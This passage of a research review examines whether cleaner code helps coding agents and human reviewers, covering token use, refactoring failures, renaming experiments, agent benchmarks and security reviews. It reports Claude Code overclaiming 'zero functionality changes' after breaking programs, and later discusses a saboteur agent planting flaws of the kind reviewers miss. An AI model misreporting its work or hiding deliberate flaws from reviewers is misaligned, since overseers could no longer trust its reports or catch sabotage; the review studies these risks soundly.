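Most of the token saving comes from the multi-module tasks. On these, the agent read about as many files in both versions but reread them half as often in the cleaner one. On single-region tasks, it read more files in the cleaner version and saved no tokens, because the clean-up had spread the logic over more places. The 75% fall in repeat reads on the control tasks means little, since it comes from only three reads on one task.

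The control tasks also show how noisy the measurements are. Input tokens rose by 3.8% on these tasks even though the relevant code was the same, and that rise is more than half the size of the 7.1% reduction.

### When a clean-up helps the agent find its way

Two tasks show why splitting up a large method helps an agent only in some cases. In one, on Commons BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java code, the agent had to add a note to the program's printed output about how each instruction affects the stack. In the messier version, two methods, each several hundred lines long, decide how to print every type of instruction. The cleaner version replaces each with a short method that passes the work to about ten named helpers.

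On the cleaner version, the agent used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files and edited 31% fewer lines. The files were no shorter, and one was longer. But the agent could find the helper it needed by searching for its name, without reading the whole method.

In Genie, the agent had to limit how many jobs a cluster can run at once. The clean-up had added helper methods around the code that launches jobs but left the dense main logic as it was. The agent had more methods to look through and still had to change the dense code, and it used 8% more input tokens on the cleaner version than on the messier one.

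The same contrast might hold for human reviewers. Named helpers should make review easier when they replace a long method, but may only add places to look when the long method remains.

### How reliable the saving is

Across ten runs of the same task on the same code, the run that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest. The effect of cleaner code also varied between tasks, from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more. Within CKAN alone, the cleaner version led to 24% fewer input tokens on one task and 44% more on another.

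In the 27 tasks that were not controls, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 and more in 11. If cleanliness made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the cleaner code would happen about 22% of the time. The average saving is plausible, but a team can't rely on seeing it in any particular task.

The saving also depends on the kind of mess. Trivedi and Schmitt reran four of the pairs after making the comments in the two versions more alike. They removed comments that only repeated the code, restored some missing documentation and deleted markers such as "TODO".

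| Pair | Rule violations per thousand lines, messier ÷ cleaner | Cognitive complexity per thousand lines, messier ÷ cleaner | Change in input tokens on cleaner code | Same, with similar comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | 7.9 | 6.4 | −29.0% | −30.6% |
| sonar-sca | 28 | 1.8 | +1.3% | −8.5% |
| sonar-caas-poc | 45 | 1.2 | +1.2% | −18.0% |
| Genie | 8.4 | 1.1 | +5.2% | +3.0% |

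The codebase with by far the largest gap in cognitive complexity also had by far the largest saving, while the two with the largest gaps in rule violations had no saving until the researchers changed the comments. This suggests that tangled structure makes more work for an agent than many rule violations do, although four pairs are too few for us to be confident.

The cleaner version of sonar-caas-poc originally had about 8,200 more lines of comments than the messier one, which may have hidden a saving from its cleaner code. Some of the 18% saving appears only because the files became shorter, but the researchers still found a 13% saving after adjusting for length. They ran each task only five times in this test and caution that it involved many manual decisions.

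Cleaning up code also uses tokens. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent used CodeScene's feedback to improve five repositories. The work took nearly 99 hours and 2.18 billion tokens, or about 436 million per repository, and cost $1,500. Maintainability improved only modestly and unevenly. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about 4 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. If a clean-up saved 7.1% of the tokens on tasks of that size, it would take about 1,500 tasks to save as many tokens as the clean-up used. A team with a large repository might reach that number, but token savings alone are a weak reason to clean up a small one.

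### Refactoring healthy and unhealthy programs

Borg and colleagues tested whether language models could refactor code without breaking it. They used 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions, each with 60 to 120 lines, at least one code smell and a set of tests. Half had a healthy CodeHealth score (9 or above). They counted a program as broken if it failed any of its tests after refactoring.

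Five mid-sized models, most with 20 to 32 billion parameters, each refactored all 5,000 programs. Because of the cost, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refactored only 1,000, first as a plain model and then inside Claude Code. A relative risk of 0.69 in the table means a model was 31% less likely to break a healthy program than an unhealthy one.

| System | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken | Relative risk (95% interval) |
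|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.9% | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 0.76 (0.71–0.82) |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 (0.61–1.12) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 (0.41–1.31) |

All five mid-sized models broke healthy programs significantly less often than unhealthy ones. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code are uncertain, but they don't rule out an effect. Claude Code broke 19 healthy programs and 26 unhealthy ones. That relative reduction is about as large as the mid-sized models', but with so few failures it could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it would prevent only about 1.4 failures per 100 programs, compared with 9 to 15 for the mid-sized models.

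Claude Code broke fewer programs partly because it attempted less. In more than 60% of the refactorings that passed their tests, the CodeHealth score did not change, and Claude Code's edits were mostly to names and formatting. It raised the score without breaking the program in 19% of cases with healthy code and 25% with unhealthy code. The same model outside Claude Code did this in 50% and 69% of cases, but broke about three times as many programs. Claude Code sometimes claimed "zero functionality changes" in its summaries, which Borg and colleagues call overconfident because it sometimes broke programs. Reviewers should not treat this claim as evidence that a refactoring is safe.

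Unlike minimal pairs, the healthy and unhealthy programs in this comparison were separate programs, and many presumably solved different problems. This is a weakness because a hard problem may lead to code that is both messier and easier to break, in which case tidying the code would not remove all of the risk. The researchers limited the length of the programs but could not make the problems equally hard.

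CodeHealth was also a poor guide to which refactorings would fail. Predictions that combined it with program length and perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, little better than guessing, although CodeHealth was the most useful of the three measures. A team could use it to estimate how often refactoring will go wrong across many files, but could not rely on it to pick out the changes that need careful review.

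### When researchers change only the names

Refactoring and rule violations affect many features of code at once, whereas renaming changes only the names. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in Python programs without changing how the programs worked, then asked language models to summarise each program or predict its output.

Summaries of whole classes got worse by the most. GPT-4o graded every model's summaries against reference answers, and the average grade for its own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. The other three models' averages fell by between 11 and 20 points. GPT-4o recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper when the class had its original names, but when the names were uninformative, GPT-4o described line by line how the code updated a grid and never mentioned the game. Summaries of competition programs changed much less,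 probably because those programs already have short, generic names.

Poor names could make human review harder even if the agent's code is correct. An agent that doesn't recognise what a class is for may write a pull request description that only repeats the diff, and the reviewer then has to work out the purpose alone.

Renaming had a smaller and less consistent effect on predicting output. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for longer classes with complex logic.

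| Model | Original names | Numbered placeholders | Lookalike characters | Words from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |

Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, lowered two models' scores by less than 2 points and the others' by 5.5 and 8.9. The test had only 37 classes, so each class counts for almost 3 points and many of the differences are too small to interpret. The results suggest that models can often follow code correctly despite a false name if they have to trace every step, but they don't show that a model would notice the false name when reviewing a change.

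Some of the drop came from less recall of memorized programs rather than poorer understanding. When Le and colleagues gave GPT-4o new inputs for competition programs with their original names, it returned the answer to the old input in 13 cases. It did so in five cases after one kind of renaming and in two after another. The familiar names had apparently triggered recall of programs from the model's training data.

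The same problem affects tests of agents in whole repositories. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks from SWE-bench Verified but replaced the names defined in each repository with unrelated words. For example, a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The replacements were consistent and readable but did not describe the code.

| Model | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, new names | Increase in input tokens |
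|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 162% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 108% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 218% |

Reordering functions within a file or rewriting code to do the same thing differently had smaller effects, lowering the share of solved tasks by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. When the researchers combined all the changes, more than 80% of the agents' extra actions involved finding and reading code. On one task from the web framework Django, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

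The researchers then tried 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model was unlikely to have seen their solutions. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, but used 22% more input tokens when the changes were made. On the older benchmark, the same changes had increased its input tokens by 255% and lowered its success rate by 11 percentage points. Much of the apparent benefit of good names on well-known projects therefore probably comes from the model's familiarity with those projects. The 22% increase is a better guide to the effect on a private codebase, although it comes from one model that solved only about 19 of the tasks.

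### Newer models and other tasks

Several follow-ups test CodeHealth on other tasks, some with newer models. In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) asked a mid-sized Qwen model to write tests for Python, Java and C++ programs. They then introduced small errors into each program and counted how many the tests caught.

For Java, the median share of errors caught rose from 35% for the least healthy programs to 95% for the healthiest. For C++, it rose from about 3% to 12%. Results for individual programs varied so much that the correlations were modest (0.21 for Java and 0.34 for C++). The researchers could score only programs whose new tests ran and passed. The least healthy programs also needed more input tokens than the healthiest, about 45% more for Java and 44% more for C++.

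Tests written for messy code may miss more errors and still pass, so cleaner code might help human reviewers indirectly. The study used competition programs and gave one model a single attempt, so a stronger agent that can run and revise its tests might do better.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and real repositories. Four AI reviewers read each of 465 pull requests by coding agents, and a fifth agent fixed the problems they reported. The work took 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point of CodeHealth. A typical healthy pull request would take 22 to 35% fewer tokens than an equally large unhealthy one.

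The saving seems to come largely from shorter files. The median file was 2,146 lines long in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group. Once the researchers accounted for file length, the link with CodeHealth was no longer statistically significant. A team that raised its CodeHealth score without shortening its files might therefore save little.

The AI reviewers wrote about as many comments on unhealthy code as on healthy code, but took more steps on the unhealthy code. The researchers did not check whether the comments were correct. The reviewers may have caught the same share of problems in both, or they may have missed more in unhealthy code because it contained more of them.

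### Why the results differ

The two main experiments gave AI very different jobs. In the refactoring experiment, most of the models had one attempt at rewriting a whole program and could not run it. Claude Code could edit files but not run commands. In the minimal-pair experiment, Claude Code could build the program, run tests and correct its own mistakes. Messy code may therefore have led to failures in the first experiment and extra work in the second, which would fit the 34% difference in how often the agent returned to files it had edited.

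Stronger models may also need less help from clean code. The effect of model strength is hard to separate from the effect of tools, because the most successful system in the refactoring experiment was also an agent with tools. Without tools, Sonnet 4.5 still tended to break more programs as CodeHealth fell, though the difference between the healthy and unhealthy groups was not significant. Trivedi and Schmitt tried a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, but it passed too few tests for a useful comparison of token use. Researchers could test whether model strength matters by giving weak and strong models the same pairs of repositories and the same tools.

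The studies also define success differently. Broken refactorings failed existing tests, so a team that runs its tests would usually catch them before review. Failures on the hidden tests in the minimal-pair experiment are closer to what a reviewer has to catch, because the agent could not see those tests. But the researchers did not score the agent's work with the repositories' existing tests, so the pass rate does not show whether cleaner code led the agent to damage other features more or less often.

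In the earlier example of 200 pull requests, 8 flawed changes got through. If clean code lowered the share of flawed changes by 31%, as with Qwen3-Coder, about 5.5 would get through. But this assumes that clean code prevents the flaws that tests miss as effectively as it prevents the flaws that tests catch, which neither experiment examined.

Employees of code-quality companies carried out both experiments. Trivedi and Schmitt also chose the repositories, made both versions of the code and prepared every task, so their choices could have biased the result. Their finding that cleaner code did not improve the pass rate is more convincing because it does not help sell their employer's product. The finding that cleaner code saves tokens needs to be replicated by an independent team.

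### What agents copy from existing code

Cleaner code could still help reviewers if it led agents to write cleaner changes. Trivedi and Schmitt did not score the code their agent wrote, but others have tested whether agents copy the existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. The researchers varied choices that don't affect whether the program works, such as naming a field `completed` or `is_completed`.

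Without examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. The task had told them to follow the existing code's conventions, so this partly shows that they obey instructions. Agents were also more likely to follow examples in closely related files. They followed three such examples 96% of the time, but followed three in a similar part of the application only 4% of the time when the closer files disagreed.

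None of these choices made the code clearly better or worse. The difference matters more for security, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares repositories that differ only in how secure the related code is. If agents copy bad habits as readily as neutral ones, messy code will lead to more messy code unless somebody intervenes. It is less clear whether that makes later tasks harder for agents, since *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that many traditional maintainability measures did not explain why agents did worse on code written by other agents.

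Writing a rule may take less work than cleaning up the code. Zhu and colleagues gave two of the agents a rule that named the preferred option and gave it priority over existing code. These agents produced working code that followed the rule in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 when they got only an example. A team could use such rules to stop agents from copying a known bad pattern. The change would then look different from the code around it, and a reviewer would need to know about the rule to tell that the difference was intended.

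## Benchmarks across repositories and on code agents wrote

Minimal pairs take a lot of work to make, and Trivedi and Schmitt had only six. Comparing agents' scores across existing repositories would be much easier. Those scores vary widely, but the repositories differ in so many ways that the variation is weak evidence about legibility. Benchmarks give better evidence of whether agents write code that the next agent or reviewer can work with.

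### Why agents do better in some repositories

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find and fix as many bugs as possible in 100 open-source repositories, without telling them what the bugs were or where to look. It used a past version of each repository that contained many bugs its maintainers later fixed, 4,068 in total. The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them. Its success rate was 55% in its best repository, but only 3.0% in the median one.

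The repository with the 55% rate may have unusually clear code, or it may just be small. The same model fixed 13.4% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines and 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. The agent had at most 1,000 steps and 12 hours in every repository, so it could spend far less effort on each line of a large one.

Chance also affects the scores, because the number of bugs per repository ranges from 4 to 239. In a repository with four bugs, an agent with a 5% chance of fixing any given bug would fix at least one, and so score 25% or more, about 19% of the time.

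The bugs also vary in difficulty. The maintainers' fixes range from one line to 3,905 lines, and some bugs are much easier to notice than others. Noticing them seems to be the main difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 75.3% of the bugs in 20 of the repositories when it was given the original bug reports.

The repositories use 22 programming languages, and models have probably seen far more code in some languages than in others. Models have probably also seen more code from popular projects. The renaming experiments suggest that this familiarity can be mistaken for a benefit of good names.

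Test quality also affects scores, because weak tests accept fixes that strict tests would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests and found many not good enough to merge.

Older benchmarks draw on too few projects to separate these causes. The 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 projects, and two of them, Django and SymPy, supply more than half (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't explain differences between the agents. But each task belongs to only one repository, so a comparison between repositories still can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the tasks.

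Statistical adjustment only partly accounts for differences between repositories. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests waited before someone merged or closed them. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation, even after Russo adjusted for the change, the agent, and the repository's size, age, language and popularity. Waiting times also varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's. Hard-to-read code could explain some of this, but so could automatic merging, busy maintainers or local rules about AI contributions.

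### When an agent builds on another agent's code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduces a method called CodeThread, which avoids most of these problems by comparing two versions of the same repository. The researchers take a task from an existing benchmark and delete the bodies of the functions it involves, keeping only their names and inputs. An agent writes the missing code, which has to pass all the existing tests. The agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the original human code.

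The researchers built chains from 1,377 tasks in 78 repositories and tested four models. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the second step started from agent code instead of human code. It covers the 406 chains usable for all four models.

| Benchmark | Chains | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
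| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success rates fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by 1.0 to 13.1 points. GPT-5 showed almost no effect on the two largest benchmarks, although an abstract of the same study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, calls the effect consistent. The changes on the two smallest benchmarks amount to one or two tasks each. The overall pattern is more convincing. Across the four models, the agent succeeded on only one version in 454 cases, and in 64% of those it was the human code.

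That does not prove the human code was easier to work with. It is the original public code, so the models may have seen it in training, along with the real solution to the second task. The tests for the second change also come from the original project, so agent code that handles an unusual input in a different but reasonable way may fail them.

The researchers then compared the two versions on cognitive complexity, number of lines and two other standard measures to see whether any of them predicted which version the agent would succeed on. None of these differences in the first change predicted the outcome. For cognitive complexity, the odds ratio was 1.00 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.48), which means no relationship.

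A change in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors was a better predictor. If the agent had made such a change in the first step, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. In some cases, the human code raises an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code substitutes an empty value and continues. But all the features together explained only a small part of the outcomes.

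A team therefore can't rely on a static score to predict whether an agent's code will cause trouble later. Substituting an empty value takes one tidy line and adds almost nothing to a complexity score. It can also hide an error from a human reviewer, much as the outer block does in the Genie example.

The finding is weaker evidence about legibility itself. Both versions had the same function names and divided the work between those functions in the same way, so the experiment could not test the large structural differences that seemed to matter most in the minimal pairs. The interval for cognitive complexity is also wide enough to include a moderate effect. No people took the second step, so a human developer might have struggled with different code.

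### Whether agents keep their own code in order

CodeThread has only two steps, but agents may change the same program dozens of times. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly, with 196 steps across 36 problems. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more languages, then adds searches based on the structure of the code, and so on. The agent sees its own earlier code but not the earlier conversation, and the instructions don't specify how to organise the program.

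The researchers tracked two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The weights are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. If a programmer splits the large function into four with a complexity of 5 each, erosion falls to 0, although a reviewer may still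 have to read all four to check one behaviour.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. One program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 as Claude Opus 4.7 added eight sets of features. A reviewer could have seen each step as a modest addition.

The 15 models in the paper include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, several versions of GPT-5, and models from Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the steps. A step counts as passed only if the program passes every test for it and for all the steps before it. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same benchmark, has results for newer models. The last row of the table gives the average that Orlanski and colleagues found in 473 open-source Python repositories.

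| Model and effort setting | Steps passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Open-source repositories | n/a | 0.34 | 0.19 |

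The newer models mostly write less repetitive code, and GPT-6 Astra's code at its highest setting is less repetitive than the average for the open-source repositories. But the newer models still concentrate complexity in a few functions. The leaderboard does not list the prompt used for each run, so some of the differences may come from the prompts rather than the models.

The comparison with open-source repositories favours people in some ways. Their code had usually been reviewed and maintained for years, while nobody reviewed the agents' code or asked the agents to clean it up. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code, but they measured growth per new feature for agents and per commit for people, and a commit may be much smaller than a feature.

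When the researchers told agents which bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the figure for the open-source repositories. Its success rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4's success rate fell by 1.5 points and GPT-5.3 Codex's did not fall, so it is uncertain how much the instructions reduce correctness. With the instructions, most models' code started cleaner but still got worse as the program grew.

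*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific habits with 21 small C++ repositories. Each task has an obvious shortcut and a solution that fits the existing design. In one, the agent has to let users type a filter such as `status=open`. It should reuse the program's existing code for reading and checking filters instead of writing a second version. Hidden tests check that the feature works, and a separate automatic check looks for the shortcut.

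The researchers tested 23 configurations of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini and Qwen models, some as agents and some as plain models. On average, they passed 36.2% of all tasks, 53.5% of tasks with one step and 20.6% of tasks with several. The best, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, passed 57.1% of all tasks. The *Needle in the Repo* website lists the same results and has no way to submit new ones, so it does not show how current models would do.

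These pass rates understate how well the agents did at design, because most of the failures were programs that did not compile or did not work. Of the 239 attempts that passed the hidden tests, 64 (about 27%) failed the design check, and 48 of those 64 were on just three of the 21 tasks.

A good design in this benchmark is not always easier to read. In one task, the agent has to make a function called `add` work for several number types. Most configurations wrote a separate one-line function for each type, which failed the check because every new type would need another line. A reviewer could still verify those lines at a glance. The filter task is more relevant to oversight because a second copy of the checking code adds new logic to verify and another place for a mistake.

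### Agents' code after the merge

Benchmarks leave out the people who assign the work and review it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests in public repositories for 90 days to see how many were undone. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from people. The differences between agents were therefore larger than any overall difference between agents and people.

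Codex may have written better code, but developers may also have given it easier jobs. Reviewers had also already filtered the changes, merging 83% of the Codex pull requests in the sample and 54% of Devin's. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are much older than current ones.

Reverts are an imperfect measure of quality. Kraishan looked for later commits to the same file with a message that suggested a revert, but those commits could have undone somebody else's change. More importantly for oversight, people revert a change only if they notice a problem, so a change with a hard-to-find flaw can stay in the code for 90 days and count as a success.

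Claude Code's changes needed 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people's, but the size of the changes could explain most of this gap. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so two follow-up commits to each would give rates of 0.4 and 3.8. Their size would also make Claude Code's changes harder to review.

### Repositories with written instructions for agents

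Many teams now keep files in their repositories that list conventions for agents to follow. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source repositories that had started using coding agents, comparing 273 that had such files with 236 that did not. They used matched repositories without agents to estimate how each group would have changed if it had not adopted them. Their main results cover projects that had not used AI coding tools before.

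After these projects adopted agents, cognitive complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them. Static analysis warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. Duplication rose by about the same amount in both groups.

The researchers present this only as an association, so it doesn't show that instructions halve the damage. The projects with instructions were more popular and more active before they adopted agents, and their developers may have reviewed code more strictly or used better models. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions in the main comparison had added them before the month they started using agents. Some teams may have written instructions because the code was already getting worse, which would make the instructions look less useful than they are.

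The difference between the groups is also uncertain. Each increase in complexity is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.18, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors that treats the groups as independent.

Experiments make it more plausible that instructions help. Instructions lowered erosion in SlopCodeBench, and an explicit rule reliably changed how agents named things in the small web application described earlier. Those instructions named specific habits or choices, whereas the field study counted any instruction file, useful or not. In a separate sample of company repositories, teams never revised 74% of their instruction files after adding them.

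### From clean code to a change that people can check

Clean starting code can help oversight through its effect on the agent only if it leads the agent to submit changes in which people find more of the flaws. None of these studies measures that. CodeThread varies who wrote the starting code but has no human reviewers. The other two benchmarks score agents' code with automatic measures, which may not match what a reviewer finds clear.

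Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that is closer to how a reviewer judges code. More than 20 open-source maintainers defined what they would accept in their own projects, with about 40 hours of work on each task. A model's score therefore reflects some of the maintainers' preferences as well as whether the code works. But a change can meet those standards and still contain a flaw that a reviewer would miss. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

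Researchers could adapt CodeThread to fill the gap. For the first step, they would supply clean and messy versions of the same human-written code, and agents would then make the second change on each. The hidden tests would identify many of the flawed changes, and reviewers who had not seen the test results would look for the flaws. Recording how many lines and files each change touches would show whether any benefit came from clearer changes or just smaller ones.

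## Whether legibility helps against deliberate flaws

The agents in these benchmarks were presumably trying to write good code. A saboteur wants a flaw to get past the reviewer, and can choose where to put it and how innocent to make it look. Results on honest errors may not carry over to sabotage, because they average over the mistakes people or agents happen to make.

A saboteur who knows what reviewers tend to miss will plant the kind of flaw they catch least often, so cleaner code helps only if it makes that kind easier to catch. Suppose an agent makes three equally common kinds of mistake, and reviewers of a messy repository catch 80%, 60% and 20% of them, or 53% overall. Cleaning up the code raises the first two rates to 90% and 80% but doesn't change the third, so the overall rate rises to 63%. Reviewers would still catch only 20% of the saboteur's flaws, because those would all be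 of the third kind.

Real saboteurs may not know reviewers' weaknesses that well, and good structure can limit where a harmful change would work. But few experiments have tested people on deliberate flaws. The best evidence on people comes from security defects, which an attacker could exploit but developers usually introduce by accident.

### What reviewers miss when nobody mentions security

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Most had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not mention security at first. Each participant's code contained one of two vulnerabilities caused by unchecked input. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. The other let users enter a negative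 quantity, which gave them an unintended benefit.

After the first review, the researchers revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let people look again.

| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The two versions of the code were nearly the same, so readability is unlikely to explain why reviewers found one flaw three times as often as the other. Those who spotted the SQL injection mostly said that it was common or that they had seen it before. Readable code may do little to help reviewers catch a flaw that they don't recognise even when they read the line that contains it.

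The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half of the participants found. Finding it had no clear effect on whether they found the vulnerability in the first review. But in eight explanations, people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer who suspects sabotage could make the same mistake in a repository with many ordinary bugs.

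A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether it helps to ask for a security review from the start. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that register users for a web service. The code wrote passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with an outdated method. Of the 33 people who got no special instructions, 3% noticed the first problem and 21% the second. Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 46% noticed the first and 61% the second. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers cut it down to seven questions relevant to the change.

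These gains of about 40 percentage points are much larger than the 10-point difference between good and bad indentation in Albayrak and Davenport's experiment, although the people and the code were different. A team worried about deliberate flaws could therefore start by asking reviewers to look for security problems, which takes far less work than cleaning up a repository. Reviewers would still miss many flaws, since more than half of the people who knew to look for security problems overlooked the passwords in the log.

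One participant who missed that problem explained that they were "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Clean code might help such reviewers by giving them no structural problems to raise, which could leave more attention for security. But they might look for finer points of design to discuss instead. Researchers could test this by giving people clean and messy versions of the same vulnerable code, with and without a request to focus on security. If clean code works by freeing attention, it should help most without that request.

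Neither experiment varied how readable the code was. Every participant's code also contained a vulnerability, so the results can't show how often reviewers would flag safe code. People who have just heard a warning may flag more code, whether or not it is safe.

### Security defects caught and missed in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They identified 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect and 374 that approved a change containing one. They built a statistical model to find out which features of the change, the file and the reviewer distinguished the two groups. The model separated the groups well, with an AUROC of 0.91.

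Three of the features in the model concern the structure of the code or the spread of the change.

| Feature | Odds that reviewers caught the defect | Closely related features left out of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra directory in the change | 24% lower | Number of files, number of changed lines |
| Each earlier commit to the file | 3% lower | Length of the file |
| Each extra point of cyclomatic complexity in the file | 12% higher | None |

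The number of directories was the model's most informative feature. This result fits the experiments in which people found fewer defects in larger changes, but the model can't separate the effects of spread and size. It also doesn't show whether modular code helps. Well-chosen module boundaries can keep a change inside one directory, as in Parnas's index program, but poor ones can spread a simple change over several.

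Reviewers also caught fewer defects in files with many earlier commits. Such files tend to be long, so this finding gives some support for keeping files short. If the effect is constant, twenty more commits would roughly halve the odds that a reviewer catches a defect.

Reviewers in Chromium OS, however, caught more of the security defects in complex files, whereas people in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The Chromium OS reviewers may have been more careful with files they knew to be difficult, or complex files may contain more of the defects that reviewers are good at catching. Complexity added little to the model, so the Chromium OS result is weak evidence that complex code is safer. But it does show that a team can't assume reviewers will catch more security defects in files with low complexity scores.

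The type of defect made a large difference.

| Type of defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Poor input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

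Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can see in a few lines and miss those that require more context or running the program. In Dunsmore's first experiment, delocalised defects, which can only be understood by reading code in several places, were also harder to find. If clear code makes the wider context easier to understand, it could help reviewers find the defects they miss most. Paul and colleagues' data can't be used to test this, because they did not measure names, documentation or how well the code was divided up.

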